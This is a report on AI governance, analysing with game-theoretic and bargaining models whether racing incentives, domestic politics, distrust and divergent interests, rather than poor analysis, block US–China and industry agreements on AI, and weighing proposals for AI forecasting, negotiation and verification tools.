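# Whether incentives, rather than a lack of analysis, block agreements on AI

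## What the sceptical claim says and how it can be tested

An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between governments, or between the companies that build AI systems, to limit, slow, inspect or report on some of that work. Interest in such agreements comes from a race among companies in the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The first to succeed may gain a large economic and military lead, but a system that escaped its makers' control could harm people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it. Even so, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham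 House, finds few international efforts that would constrain the most advanced systems. Most go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

Researchers disagree about what blocks agreements on AI. Some put part of the blame on poor analysis. They say that nobody forecasts the risks well, that checks on a rival are costly and intrusive, and that negotiators look at only a few of the deals open to them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification for such reasons. Sceptics answer that the parties already understand their position, and that better analysis would not bring them closer to agreement because they gain from racing, face opposition at home, distrust one another and want different things. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, write that international governance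 of AI may fail not through "a lack of foresight" but because the political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination on many questions close to impossible.

### The agreements in question

The most demanding proposals would have states limit or halt training, the computing-heavy process that produces a new AI model. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats such a moratorium as a choice that two rival states each make. An inspection agreement would let outsiders examine data centres, training processes or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). The least demanding proposal is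 incident reporting, in which each side tells the other when one of its systems has done something dangerous.

Companies could also promise one another to pace development or share safety standards. Pacing means slowing or pausing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. In March 2023, an open letter from the same institute asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and it drew more than 30,000 signatures. Shared safety standards would commit rivals to the same tests before a release or the same procedure after an accident. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, the leading labs lack even a standard protocol for reporting serious incidents, and problems stay inside a company until they become public scandals.

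These promises differ greatly in how much they require each side to give up. An accident hotline lets each side continue its programme, while a moratorium asks each side to give up an advantage that it may consider decisive. A conclusion about the moratorium may therefore not apply to the hotline, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains.

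### A counterfactual test

The dispute is about whether governments and AI companies would sign an agreement if all of them had the best available analysis and nothing else changed.

"Analysis" here covers forecasts of what AI systems will do and how likely a disaster is, a thorough search through possible deals, and workable designs for checking compliance. It could change what a party believes and which deals it knows about. Everything else stays the same, including what each party wants, who holds office, what a legislature will ratify, how many chips each side owns and which secrets it keeps, so an analyst in Washington with perfect methods still has no access to files in Beijing. The fairest version of the question also assumes that each party knows the others have the same analysis, because a government that trusts a forecast may still race if it thinks its rival hasn't read it.

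An analytic obstacle to agreement is one that better analysis could remove, such as missing forecasts, undiscovered options or poor ways to check compliance. An incentive obstacle is a reason not to agree that would remain even after better analysis. Both kinds can arise in a dispute over the same topic. For example, a government might turn inspectors away because they would see its model weights. That obstacle is analytic if engineers could design a check that keeps the weights hidden. A government that turns inspectors away because it plans to cheat has an incentive obstacle, but the other parties may be unable to tell the two refusals apart.

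The sceptical claim has a strong and a moderate version. According to the strong version, analysis adds nothing, so every party that would refuse an agreement today would also refuse with perfect forecasts, easy ways to check compliance and a full list of possible deals. A single clear case in which a new forecast or method of checking led a party that had refused to change its mind and sign would refute this version. According to the moderate version, analysis helps somewhat, but more agreements fail because the parties lack other things, such as trust, domestic support or a fair division of the gains. One case cannot refute this claim about proportions, so testing it requires comparing how many failures each obstacle explains.

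Wilkinson and colleagues take a view close to the moderate version. They expect rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, but their Chatham House paper recommends drafting treaties, building expert networks and opening diplomatic back-channels now. They draw on three earlier crises: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that responses work best where institutions and monitoring already exist, and that attempts to build these from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. In their view, preparation is valuable, but rapid progress still depends on an event that changes what the parties stand to lose.

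Nobody can run the test directly, but formal models come close because they can give both players the same information. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, models two countries that share one view of the benefits and risks. Each chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the advantage of coming first is large enough compared with the shared danger, both accelerate, so shared analysis does not by itself rule out a race. However, the modellers choose the payoffs, and the dispute is largely about whether real governments believe they face such payoffs and would still believe it after reading better forecasts.

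### Aims, beliefs, options and constraints

Dividing a decision into parts helps show where analysis could affect it. Elster (1989), in *Desires and Opportunities*, describes an action as the result of two filters. First, physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints rule out most of what a person might conceivably do, leaving an opportunity set. Then a mechanism such as rational choice or a social norm determines which action in that set the person takes. Another chapter with the same title adds that explaining an action may also require considering the person's beliefs.

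A government's or company's choice can be described in four parts. Its aims are the outcomes it wants, such as security, profit or survival. Its beliefs are what it expects to follow from each course of action. Its options are the courses of action it has noticed and could take. Its constraints are the limits others impose, such as a legislature that must ratify a treaty or investors who would take their money elsewhere. In Elster's scheme constraints determine the options, but this report separates the two because negotiators can overlook a deal that no constraint forbids.

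In ordinary speech, "incentives" covers all four: aims, options, beliefs and constraints. The Chatham House chapter on barriers to AI governance illustrates this. It says the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses, which is a point about options. Washington also currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation, which is an aim. China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Its aim is secrecy, but its refusal also depends on whether anyone can offer a check that needs no such access, which is a point about options. The costs of failed governance are "still poorly understood", which concerns beliefs, and international institutions cannot enforce their decisions, which is a constraint. The chapter also lists the absence of a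 shared basic assessment of risk among the barriers. This fits awkwardly with the denial that foresight is lacking, unless the denial is about experts and the barrier is about governments.

Advocates of AI tools also use the word "incentives". Forethought begins by observing that "Local incentives sometimes prevent groups" from reaching outcomes that would benefit everyone, then describes negotiators who miss a good deal and parties who would sign if they could trust each other to comply. These are problems with the parties' options and beliefs. A sceptic who hears that AI tools might overcome bad incentives is likely to think of aims instead, and to find it absurd that software could persuade a government to stop wanting to win. An advocate who hears "incentives, not analysis" may think the sceptic is denying that any government has ever misjudged a risk. Both can be right, because they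 may have different parts of the decision in mind.

### Racing and restraint as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the sceptical claim. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A payoff is what a party expects to gain or lose from an outcome, given its aims and beliefs. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each cell.

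| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, although both would have got 6 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The fear of holding back alone is easy to find in public debate. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the table, this is the outcome where the side that holds back gets 1 and its rival gets 10.

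If the value of mutual restraint rises from 6 to 12, above the 10 that a lone racer gets, the result is an assurance game. Each side now prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race, because racing then gives it 4 and restraint only 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, restraint is worth 12*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so A prefers restraint once *p* exceeds 0.6. With the original payoffs, A prefers racing at every value of *p*, so it would race even if it believed B's promise to hold back.

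Scholars disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or assurance game, because of the dangers that racing creates. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, the race can be either game, depending on factors such as how much states fear losing control of the technology.

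Even if the race is an assurance game, how hard it is to solve is debatable. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is a study of why states fight wars that do great harm to both sides. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. Roussel and colleagues take the fear of being exploited more seriously and treat diplomatic trust as the deciding factor.

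The table also leaves out time. Abraham and colleagues note that patient players who meet repeatedly, with no known last round, can sustain restraint by threatening to race after any betrayal. But AGI arrives once, and its arrival ends the game. Repetition may then help little, because a player who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight.

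Better analysis can alter this game by changing a payoff, changing *p*, or adding a choice missing from the table, such as restraint under inspection. Payoffs depend partly on beliefs, so they can change even when aims stay the same. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how harmful they believe losing control would be, whether or not they are right.

### Why parties miss deals that both would prefer

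The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to having no deal. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither side minds risk for its own sake, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range exists because fighting wastes something the two sides could have divided. Mistaken beliefs can prevent them from recognising it. If both people are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

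Disagreement of that kind has several sources, and analysis helps with some more than others. Fearon names emotional bias, the complexity of the world, and private information, meaning facts that one party knows and has reason to hide or misstate. Analysts can work on complexity, but private information is harder to deal with. A used-car seller will call the car sound even if he knows the gearbox is faulty, so the buyer learns nothing from the assurance. Fearon makes the same argument about states. If saying "we will fight" always wins concessions, a state will say it regardless of its real intentions, and its rival will discount the words. Fearon thinks we need to explain what stops the parties from disclosing what they know.

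A deal can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. In a commitment problem, a party would later gain by breaking the deal, and nothing can hold that party to it. For example, a builder wants the money before starting work and the customer wants to pay at the end. Without courts, each expects the other to take the benefit and walk away, so the house never gets built. Fearon emphasises that the parties may understand each other's motives perfectly, since the distrust comes from the situation. Mutual restraint in the first table is a deal of this kind. It lies inside the bargaining range because each side gets 6 instead of 4, but each would still gain by breaking it.

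Verification is checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. A landlord who reads the electricity meter instead of relying on the tenant's figure is verifying. The reading exposes a false figure but does not collect the money, so verification helps with a commitment problem only if the injured party can respond to a violation. A lack of verification can also prevent a deal that would suit everyone. Roussel and colleagues treat self-interest as necessary but not always sufficient for a moratorium, because states may be unable to check one another's compliance.

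## The sceptical case: four obstacles that more analysis would not remove

Sceptics can accept that governments understand AI poorly and still expect most agreements to fail. They point to four obstacles: the gain from racing, opposition at home, distrust and divergent interests. Each works differently, so a forecast or inspection scheme that weakens one may not affect the others.

### Who holds this view

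Wilkinson and colleagues trace the deadlock to a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players, which they think better-run summits or clearer principles would not fix. They also point to governments' limited capacity. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major private labs spend in a week. Regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports, so a government that signed a treaty might be unable to enforce it on its own companies. Better forecasts would not help with enforcement, though a larger budget would.

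In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI scholar Anton Leicht argues that meaningful international agreements are nearly impossible before powerful AI arrives, because no major AI power has a reason to push for terms that the others could accept. He disagrees with the many safety advocates who, he writes, assume that some scheme would fit everyone's preferences and that the task is to find it.

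His account of the United States is the most detailed. American companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable ones, and the country controls a major part of the AI chip supply, so few AI treaties would achieve much without it. But Washington needs little from other governments on AI because, as Wilkinson and colleagues also argue, it can regulate its own companies without a treaty. Governments sometimes seek international rules so that their firms face one standard everywhere, but the United States has no AI standard to export. It does want other things from foreign governments, such as manufacturing, military bases and help with export controls. In principle, they could offer these in exchange for an AI deal, but Leicht judges that Washington is unwilling to make even minor concessions to its allies.

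He says he is no expert on China's internal incentives, and what he says about China mostly concerns other countries. He argues that Washington would suspect anyone who joined a Chinese-led process, and that countries that depend on American chips and models cannot risk that. This explains why others would not follow Beijing, but not what Beijing itself would accept.

The governments of middle powers such as Britain, Germany and India know and care less about AI than the two governments they would want to restrain, and anything they propose can look like an attempt to catch up. Britain tried to establish a lasting series of AI safety summits, but other participants stopped following its focus on safety as they began to care about AI, and France eventually dropped that focus altogether. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many developing countries put access to chips, data and computing power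 ahead of writing their own rules.

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an earlier statement of the case written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, puts more of the blame on companies. It argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Leverage moved to industry along with the research. In 2014 universities released most machine-learning models. By 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. International organisations admit states and often strongly oppose the direct participation of companies, so the firms whose conduct matters most are left out.

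Some researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, argue along similar lines. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange from 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that chemical weapons had been much easier to ban than advanced AI would be, because people found them awful and nobody was making large profits from the factories that could produce them. He expected the many countries that profit from AI to be extremely reluctant to sign a treaty, especially if it let the United States and China forge ahead. He thought a ban would take an effort on the scale of a world war, including credible threats of force against former allies. Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that AI would be much harder to ban and added that chemical weapons had little military use.

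Sceptics therefore disagree about where the blockage is. Wilkinson and colleagues and Leicht focus mostly on the two leading powers. Yudkowsky found it odd that Ngo ranked a step Washington and Beijing could take by themselves as harder than steps that required other developed countries to comply. Yudkowsky thinks a measure gets harder to agree on as more countries are involved and as their elites and publics want it less.

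None of these writers tests the claim against a sample of failed negotiations. They infer incentives from what governments do, but from outside, a government that ignores AI because it doesn't understand it looks much like one that has no reason to act. Leicht himself counts differing beliefs about AI as a second obstacle. The theory of conflict is useful here because it offers a way to examine whether governments would still fail to agree if everyone were well informed.

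### Racing: the gain from moving alone

A prisoner's dilemma takes the gain from racing alone as given. Such a gain can come from what Fearon calls a first-strike advantage, the benefit of attacking before the other side does. In his example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20. Suppose whoever attacks first wins the $100 three times out of four. Attacking first is then worth 0.75 × $100 − $20 = $55. No split of $100 gives both people $55, so whatever they agree, at least one of them does better by striking first. This is true even if both know every figure, including the $40 that the fight would waste.

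More generally, let the prize be worth 1, and let *p*<sub>F</sub> be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and *p*<sub>S</sub> A's chance if B does. Neither side gains by attacking if A's share is between *p*<sub>F</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of fighting. Such a split exists only if *p*<sub>F</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub> is no larger than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the example, the gap is 0.5 and the costs total 0.4, so no such split exists.

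An AI race would fit this pattern if a state that quietly broke a pause could gain a lead that its rival could never close. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI rivalry and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

With perfect forecasts, both governments would know how large the gap really is. If a short lead is worth less than they thought, perhaps because rivals copy new methods within months, knowing this would make safe deals possible again. But if a short lead is decisive, the forecasts would confirm that each side should try to move first, and a government that had been relaxed about the race would have a reason to hurry.

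Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) give sceptics a stronger result in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. They show that rivals can choose to fight even when neither is mistaken about anything, provided that doing better than the opponent today leads to doing better tomorrow. A settlement shares what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

In a simplified example, two rivals share an income of 100 a year and have already paid for this year's weapons. If they settle, each gets 50 this year and 50 next year, but must spend 15 next year on weapons to deter the other, so peace is worth 85 to each over the two years. If they fight this year, the fighting destroys 20 and the winner takes the remaining 80. Next year the winner takes all 100 and needs no weapons, because the rival is gone. With even odds, each expects 40 this year and 50 next year.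 That total of 90 is more than the 85 from settling, so both choose to fight. If they cared only about the first year, they would settle, since 50 is more than 40.

In this model, peace is therefore harder to keep when the future matters more, because the winner of one round starts the next one stronger, or without a rival. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a long future helps the players keep to restraint. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the model's prediction in the laboratory and found that open conflict did become more likely as the future mattered more. The subjects were not governments, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in a contest between states. The parallel with AI is still close if a lead compounds, for example because the best AI system helps its owner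 build the next one.

The outcome also depends on quantities that governments may misjudge. In the example, settlement is the better choice if a fight destroys more than 30, or if keeping the peace costs each side less than 10 a year. Two governments that estimate the damage at 20 when it is really 40 would fight by mistake, and a forecast could prevent that. If the damage really is 20, they would fight even after reading the forecast.

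### Domestic politics: a deal must also pass at home

The argument so far has treated each state as a single actor. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with each other abroad and must also win ratification at home. Ratification may be formal, as when two-thirds of the voting senators must approve a US treaty, or informal, as when a ruling party needs the support of its army. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would be ratified at home a country's win-set. Two countries can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

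The American and Chinese leaders could both be content with nine inspections a year of each other's data centres and still fail to get a treaty. This would happen if the Senate refused to ratify fewer than twelve because it feared cheating, and officials in Beijing refused to tolerate more than six because they feared spying. Faster negotiation or a better mediator would not help, since each leader would already know what the other wanted and the disagreement would be between their constituencies.

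An AI agreement is likely to produce small win-sets (the sets of deals that each country would ratify) because its costs and benefits fall on different people. A chip maker or an AI company can estimate what a pause would cost it, and the amount may justify a large lobbying budget. The benefit is a somewhat lower chance of disaster, spread over everyone alive and people not yet born, few of whom will fund lobbying. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million that year. They also describe how France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully pressed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many products depend.

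The largest companies sometimes ask for regulation. The Just Security essay suggests they do so partly because they hope friendly rules will protect their position and raise their competitors' costs. Industry support is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a strict agreement could pass. States also worry about one another, since a government that regulates firmly may drive companies to a country that does not.

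The people who decide may also bear little of the harm their decisions cause. Fearon notes that leaders who start a war can enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He leaves this mechanism out of his theory, which treats each state as a single rational actor, but he thinks it is very important in practice. An official might gain prestige from winning the AI race and bear only a small share of the harm if it went wrong. That official would have a reason to race even with a reliable estimate of the total harm.

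Analysis can partly address this obstacle. A leader can use it to find out which version of a treaty would pass, and it can correct voters who underrate a danger. But it does not organise those voters, and companies can use the same analysis to learn exactly what they stand to lose. A leader may also sign in good faith and then fail to deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and it happened to President Woodrow Wilson when the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. A rival who remembers such cases will discount a sincere promise.

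Yet in Putnam's own opening case, an international deal changed domestic politics. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Some officials in each country already favoured the step but had been losing the argument. The foreign demand, and the concession that came with it, helped them win. Domestic opposition was real in both countries, but it depended partly on what the other country offered.

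### Distrust: nobody can bind their future conduct

Many explanations of conflict rely on anarchy, the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements between states. Fearon thinks this is too vague. If fighting harms both sides, the lack of an enforcer does not explain why they would reject a better bargain. An explanation has to identify which promise each side would later want to break. Fearon describes three situations in which such a promise prevents a deal, and one of them is a first-strike advantage.

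Another obstacle is a shift in power. Suppose that country A leads in AI and that a pause would let country B catch up. A pause is worth so much to B that it would promise to leave A most of the benefits. Five years later, however, B would be as strong as A and could demand half, and nothing would force it to honour the earlier split. A therefore refuses to pause. Neither country has misread the other, and B may intend to keep its promise when it makes it. But A must decide now, and B will have less reason to keep the promise once it has caught up.

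The last situation arises when the thing under negotiation is a source of strength. Fearon's example is strategic territory, such as high ground that makes the next attack easier. A state that gives it up cannot be sure the other side will not come back and demand more. Model weights and data centres might work the same way. A government that opens them to inspection or shuts them down will be in a weaker position if the talks resume.

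Economists have studied the same problem inside a single country. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce the result will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the legal rights at the start. If a factory's smoke costs a laundry $100 and a filter costs $60, the factory will install a filter whether the law favours it or the laundry, and the law determines only who pays. A political version of the theorem would predict that societies choose efficient policies whoever is in power, because the winners from a good policy could always compensate the losers.

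Daron Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why politics does not work like that. A court can enforce a deal between the factory and the laundry, but no court can enforce one against those who hold political power. A ruler might block a new industry that would enrich the country because it would also create a class able to overthrow him. The industrialists could promise him a pension in return for letting them grow, but once he lost power they would have no reason to pay it. He could instead keep power and promise not to seize their profits, but they would have no reason to believe him. With no credible deal available, the country stays poor even though everyone can see the better outcome.

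Acemoglu contrasts this explanation with one in which societies choose bad policies because their leaders hold mistaken beliefs about what works. The dispute about AI agreements is between the same two explanations. Advice is the right remedy if agreements fail mainly because of mistaken beliefs, but if they fail because nobody can commit, the parties need a penalty for breaking promises. A race for superintelligence would be an extreme case of the second problem, since the winner might become strong enough to ignore any promise to share the benefits.

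Weapons treaties show that checking whether countries keep a promise and getting them to keep it are separate problems. In an exchange with Ngo and Yudkowsky, Shulman recalled that the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to a ban, and that the United States could not be sure it was doing so. Better detection might have exposed that programme, but it would have done less for the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which Leicht considers unusually effective. Iran mostly complied at first, but the deal fell apart after the United States withdrew in 2018. The withdrawal resulted from a change of government in Washington, which inspections in Iran could not have prevented.

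Complete information would remove the distrust between two states that wrongly suspect each other of planning to cheat, because each could see the other's plans. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes the general point that ending such uncertainty allows peaceful outcomes. Complete information cannot help when the suspicion is correct, or when a state has no plan to cheat today but will have good reason to later.

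### Divergent interests: preferring the race to any deal

The simplest explanation for the lack of an agreement is that one party does not want one. Fearon warns that people accept this explanation too easily. Because war is costly, as in the $100 example, some settlement should suit both sides better than fighting. Yet scholars often assume that two states can reach a deadlock in which both prefer war to every possible settlement.

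Fearon also answers the objection that some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He argues that states can usually get around this problem by paying each other or by linking one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When such solutions are unavailable, Fearon thinks the cause usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the prize. Nobody in 1870 proposed that two rival princes take turns as king of Spain, because the idea would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home.

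Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. Two states could settle who gets a throne by a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. The lottery fails only if the loser will not accept the result. On this view, a state that says it cannot share superintelligence does not trust anyone to honour an arrangement for sharing it.

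Fearon's argument against deadlock may not apply to AI, however. It assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, and he makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Few states do, but racing to build AI can bring benefits even to the side that comes second, such as economic growth, new medicines and better weapons. Suppose the two people dividing $100 would each gain $20 from competing for it instead of losing $20. Each then expects 0.5 × $100 + $20 = $70 from the contest. No split of $100 gives both of them $70, so the bargaining range is empty, even if they trust each other completely and have an honest court to enforce their deal.

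Whether the AI race is like this depends on how its benefits compare with its dangers. If racing brings a substantial risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, it does more harm than good and a bargaining range exists. If the risk is small, some parties may be better off racing. Forecasts therefore matter more directly to this obstacle than to the others, but they may not favour an agreement. An honest analysis that found the risk to be low would strengthen the sceptics' case.

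Parties also differ in what they want from a deal. A country without frontier companies may care more about access to AI than about slowing it down, so a moratorium offers it little. It might still sign if the leading powers shared the technology. The Just Security essay proposes something like this, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully in exchange for a commitment not to turn it into weapons. But the author sees large difficulties. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and weapons based on AI may be neither. Governments also negotiated the nuclear bargain while people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

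A full search of the possible deals would show whether some package of this kind suits everyone, but it would not make a government care about a danger to future generations or value its rival's safety if it doesn't already. If two parties still disagree about what matters after hearing all the facts, an analyst can at most find a trade in which each gives up what it values less.

### Whether the incentives are fixed

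All four mechanisms explain why well-informed parties could fail to agree. The sceptical conclusion also requires that the incentives stay as they are, and none of the mechanisms shows that they will. If they can change, the question is what changes them and whether better analysis is one of the causes.

The sceptics' own examples show that incentives can change. Leicht opens with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race among the victors of the First World War. He says that reasonable argument had not stopped the race in the four years since the war. Governments signed once Britain could no longer afford to build more ships and the United States had little need for them. Leicht fairly uses the case to show that incentives come first, but they also changed within a few years, partly because of a budget problem that a good analyst might have foreseen. He does not say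 what the negotiators knew or when they learned it, so we cannot tell from the case whether better forecasts would have led to an earlier treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to lead to agreements on AI that arguments cannot bring about, partly by changing how leaders weigh benefits and drawbacks. A crisis does this partly by giving leaders information. A reactor explosion, for example, shows them a danger that existed before the accident and that experts had described. A forecast that leaders believed could therefore have some of the same effect. But unlike a forecast, a crisis also weakens the people who can veto a decision and gives officials emergency powers.

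Ngo expected evidence to accumulate in a similar way. In the 2021 exchange, he predicted that arguments for taking alignment seriously would become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong aims. He thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into the problem as they had into fighting COVID-19. He then decided that the measures under discussion needed more effort than that, and became less optimistic about governance. He believed that incentives would improve, but doubted that they would improve enough.

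The same exchange contains a small example of analysis changing a sceptic's mind. Yudkowsky had compared a ban on AI to a ban on advanced metal forging, which is practised all over the world. Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print their circuits. If developers need large amounts of computing power, controlling that chain would be vastly easier than controlling metal forging. Yudkowsky then lowered his estimate of the cooperation a ban would need from the level of the Second World War to perhaps that of the First, though he worried that this would not be enough for long if other countries began to copy the supply chain. Shulman later guessed that the world would take between two and ten years to replace ASML and its suppliers, which Yudkowsky found reasonable. Shulman had identified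 a way for a ban to work with fewer willing countries, though no country had become more willing to sign.

In the models above, agreement depends on whether certain quantities, such as the damage a fight would do or the size of the first mover's advantage, cross a threshold. Analysis can change the outcome if the parties are close to a threshold and wrong about which side of it they are on, or if someone finds a less burdensome arrangement that moves the threshold. It changes nothing if the parties are far from the threshold and know where they stand. A sceptic who claims that more analysis would not help at all would have to show that every important government is in that position. The essays and papers above offer judgements about this but no measurements.

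Governments can also move further from agreement. Leicht observes that the great powers are recognising the strategic value of their leading models and have started to guard them closely. Engineers have made progress on ways to verify an agreement, but as governments understand AI better, they also become less willing to let foreign inspectors near it. They learn about its benefits as well as its dangers, and Leicht expects their priorities to shift radically each time their understanding grows. Terms that suited every party when talks began may no longer suit any of them by the time the text is ready to sign.

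## The case that analysis can change incentives

Governments' priorities change as they learn about AI, which Leicht lists as one reason talks collapse. Advocates of better analysis see this as an opportunity, because forecasters, mediators and engineers might be able to influence incentives that change as governments learn.

### Three routes from analysis to agreement

In their Forethought proposal of March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that local incentives can block good outcomes, such as developing AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe. But they think some AI applications could help groups coordinate anyway.

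With forecasting tools, governments would learn what new AI systems are likely to do, and how that would affect their rivalries, early enough to prepare. One government could use such a tool alone, but Forethought sees a further benefit if rivals trust the same one. An AI forecaster with a strong record across many subjects could bring their expectations closer together. For example, two governments that are each sure of winning a race might learn from its forecasts that at least one of them is wrong.

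Negotiation tools would look for deals that diplomats miss, as they most often do when time is short, many parties take part or nobody can speak openly. An AI system could examine a huge range of possible agreements and estimate what different coalitions would think of each. It could also work with information that governments keep secret from each other. Two governments could each give a sealed system the least they would accept, and if it revealed only whether a deal was possible, neither would have to disclose its minimum to the other.

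Verification tools are meant for parties that only distrust keeps from agreeing. AI could improve monitoring, or act as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions themselves. Enforcement would go beyond analysis because it changes what a party can gain by cheating, even when everyone already knows the facts.

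Developers can start building these tools without a treaty, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires consensus. Forethought therefore recommends collecting specialised training data, writing tests for skills such as negotiation, and persuading those who control computing power to set some aside for this work. It expects this to bring some applications forward by only weeks or months, and others perhaps by years. Even a few months could matter if a protective tool then arrives before the danger it addresses. The proposal describes what such tools might do, but includes no trial in a real negotiation.

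### Payoffs depend on beliefs

Analysis could change governments' incentives, because their payoffs depend partly on what they believe. Similarly, a homeowner who wants a dry house may refuse to pay for a roof repair because he thinks the roof is sound. A surveyor's report can persuade him to pay without changing what he wants.

In the first table of this report, a state that races alone gets 10 and a state in mutual restraint gets 6. Suppose the 10 is the value of a race that ends well, a disaster is worth −10, and mutual restraint avoids the disaster. If *q* is the probability of disaster, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 10 − 20*q*, which is less than 6 when *q* is above 20 per cent. A government that puts *q* at 5 per cent values racing alone at 9 and prefers it to mutual restraint, while a government with the same goals that puts *q* at 30 per cent values racing alone at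 4 and prefers restraint.

If the true figure is 30 per cent, the government that believes it is 5 per cent has misjudged its own interest as well as the danger. It can sincerely say that slowing down would hurt it and still be wrong. But a government that believed the figure was 30 per cent and learned that it was 5 would have a new reason to race.

### How changed beliefs could change the game

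Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop this argument most fully. They answer the view that a state, usually the United States, serves its own interest by racing to build AGI. Its proponents typically assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets that power, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant these assumptions. They argue from national self-interest alone, so their conclusion doesn't require governments to care about other countries' citizens.

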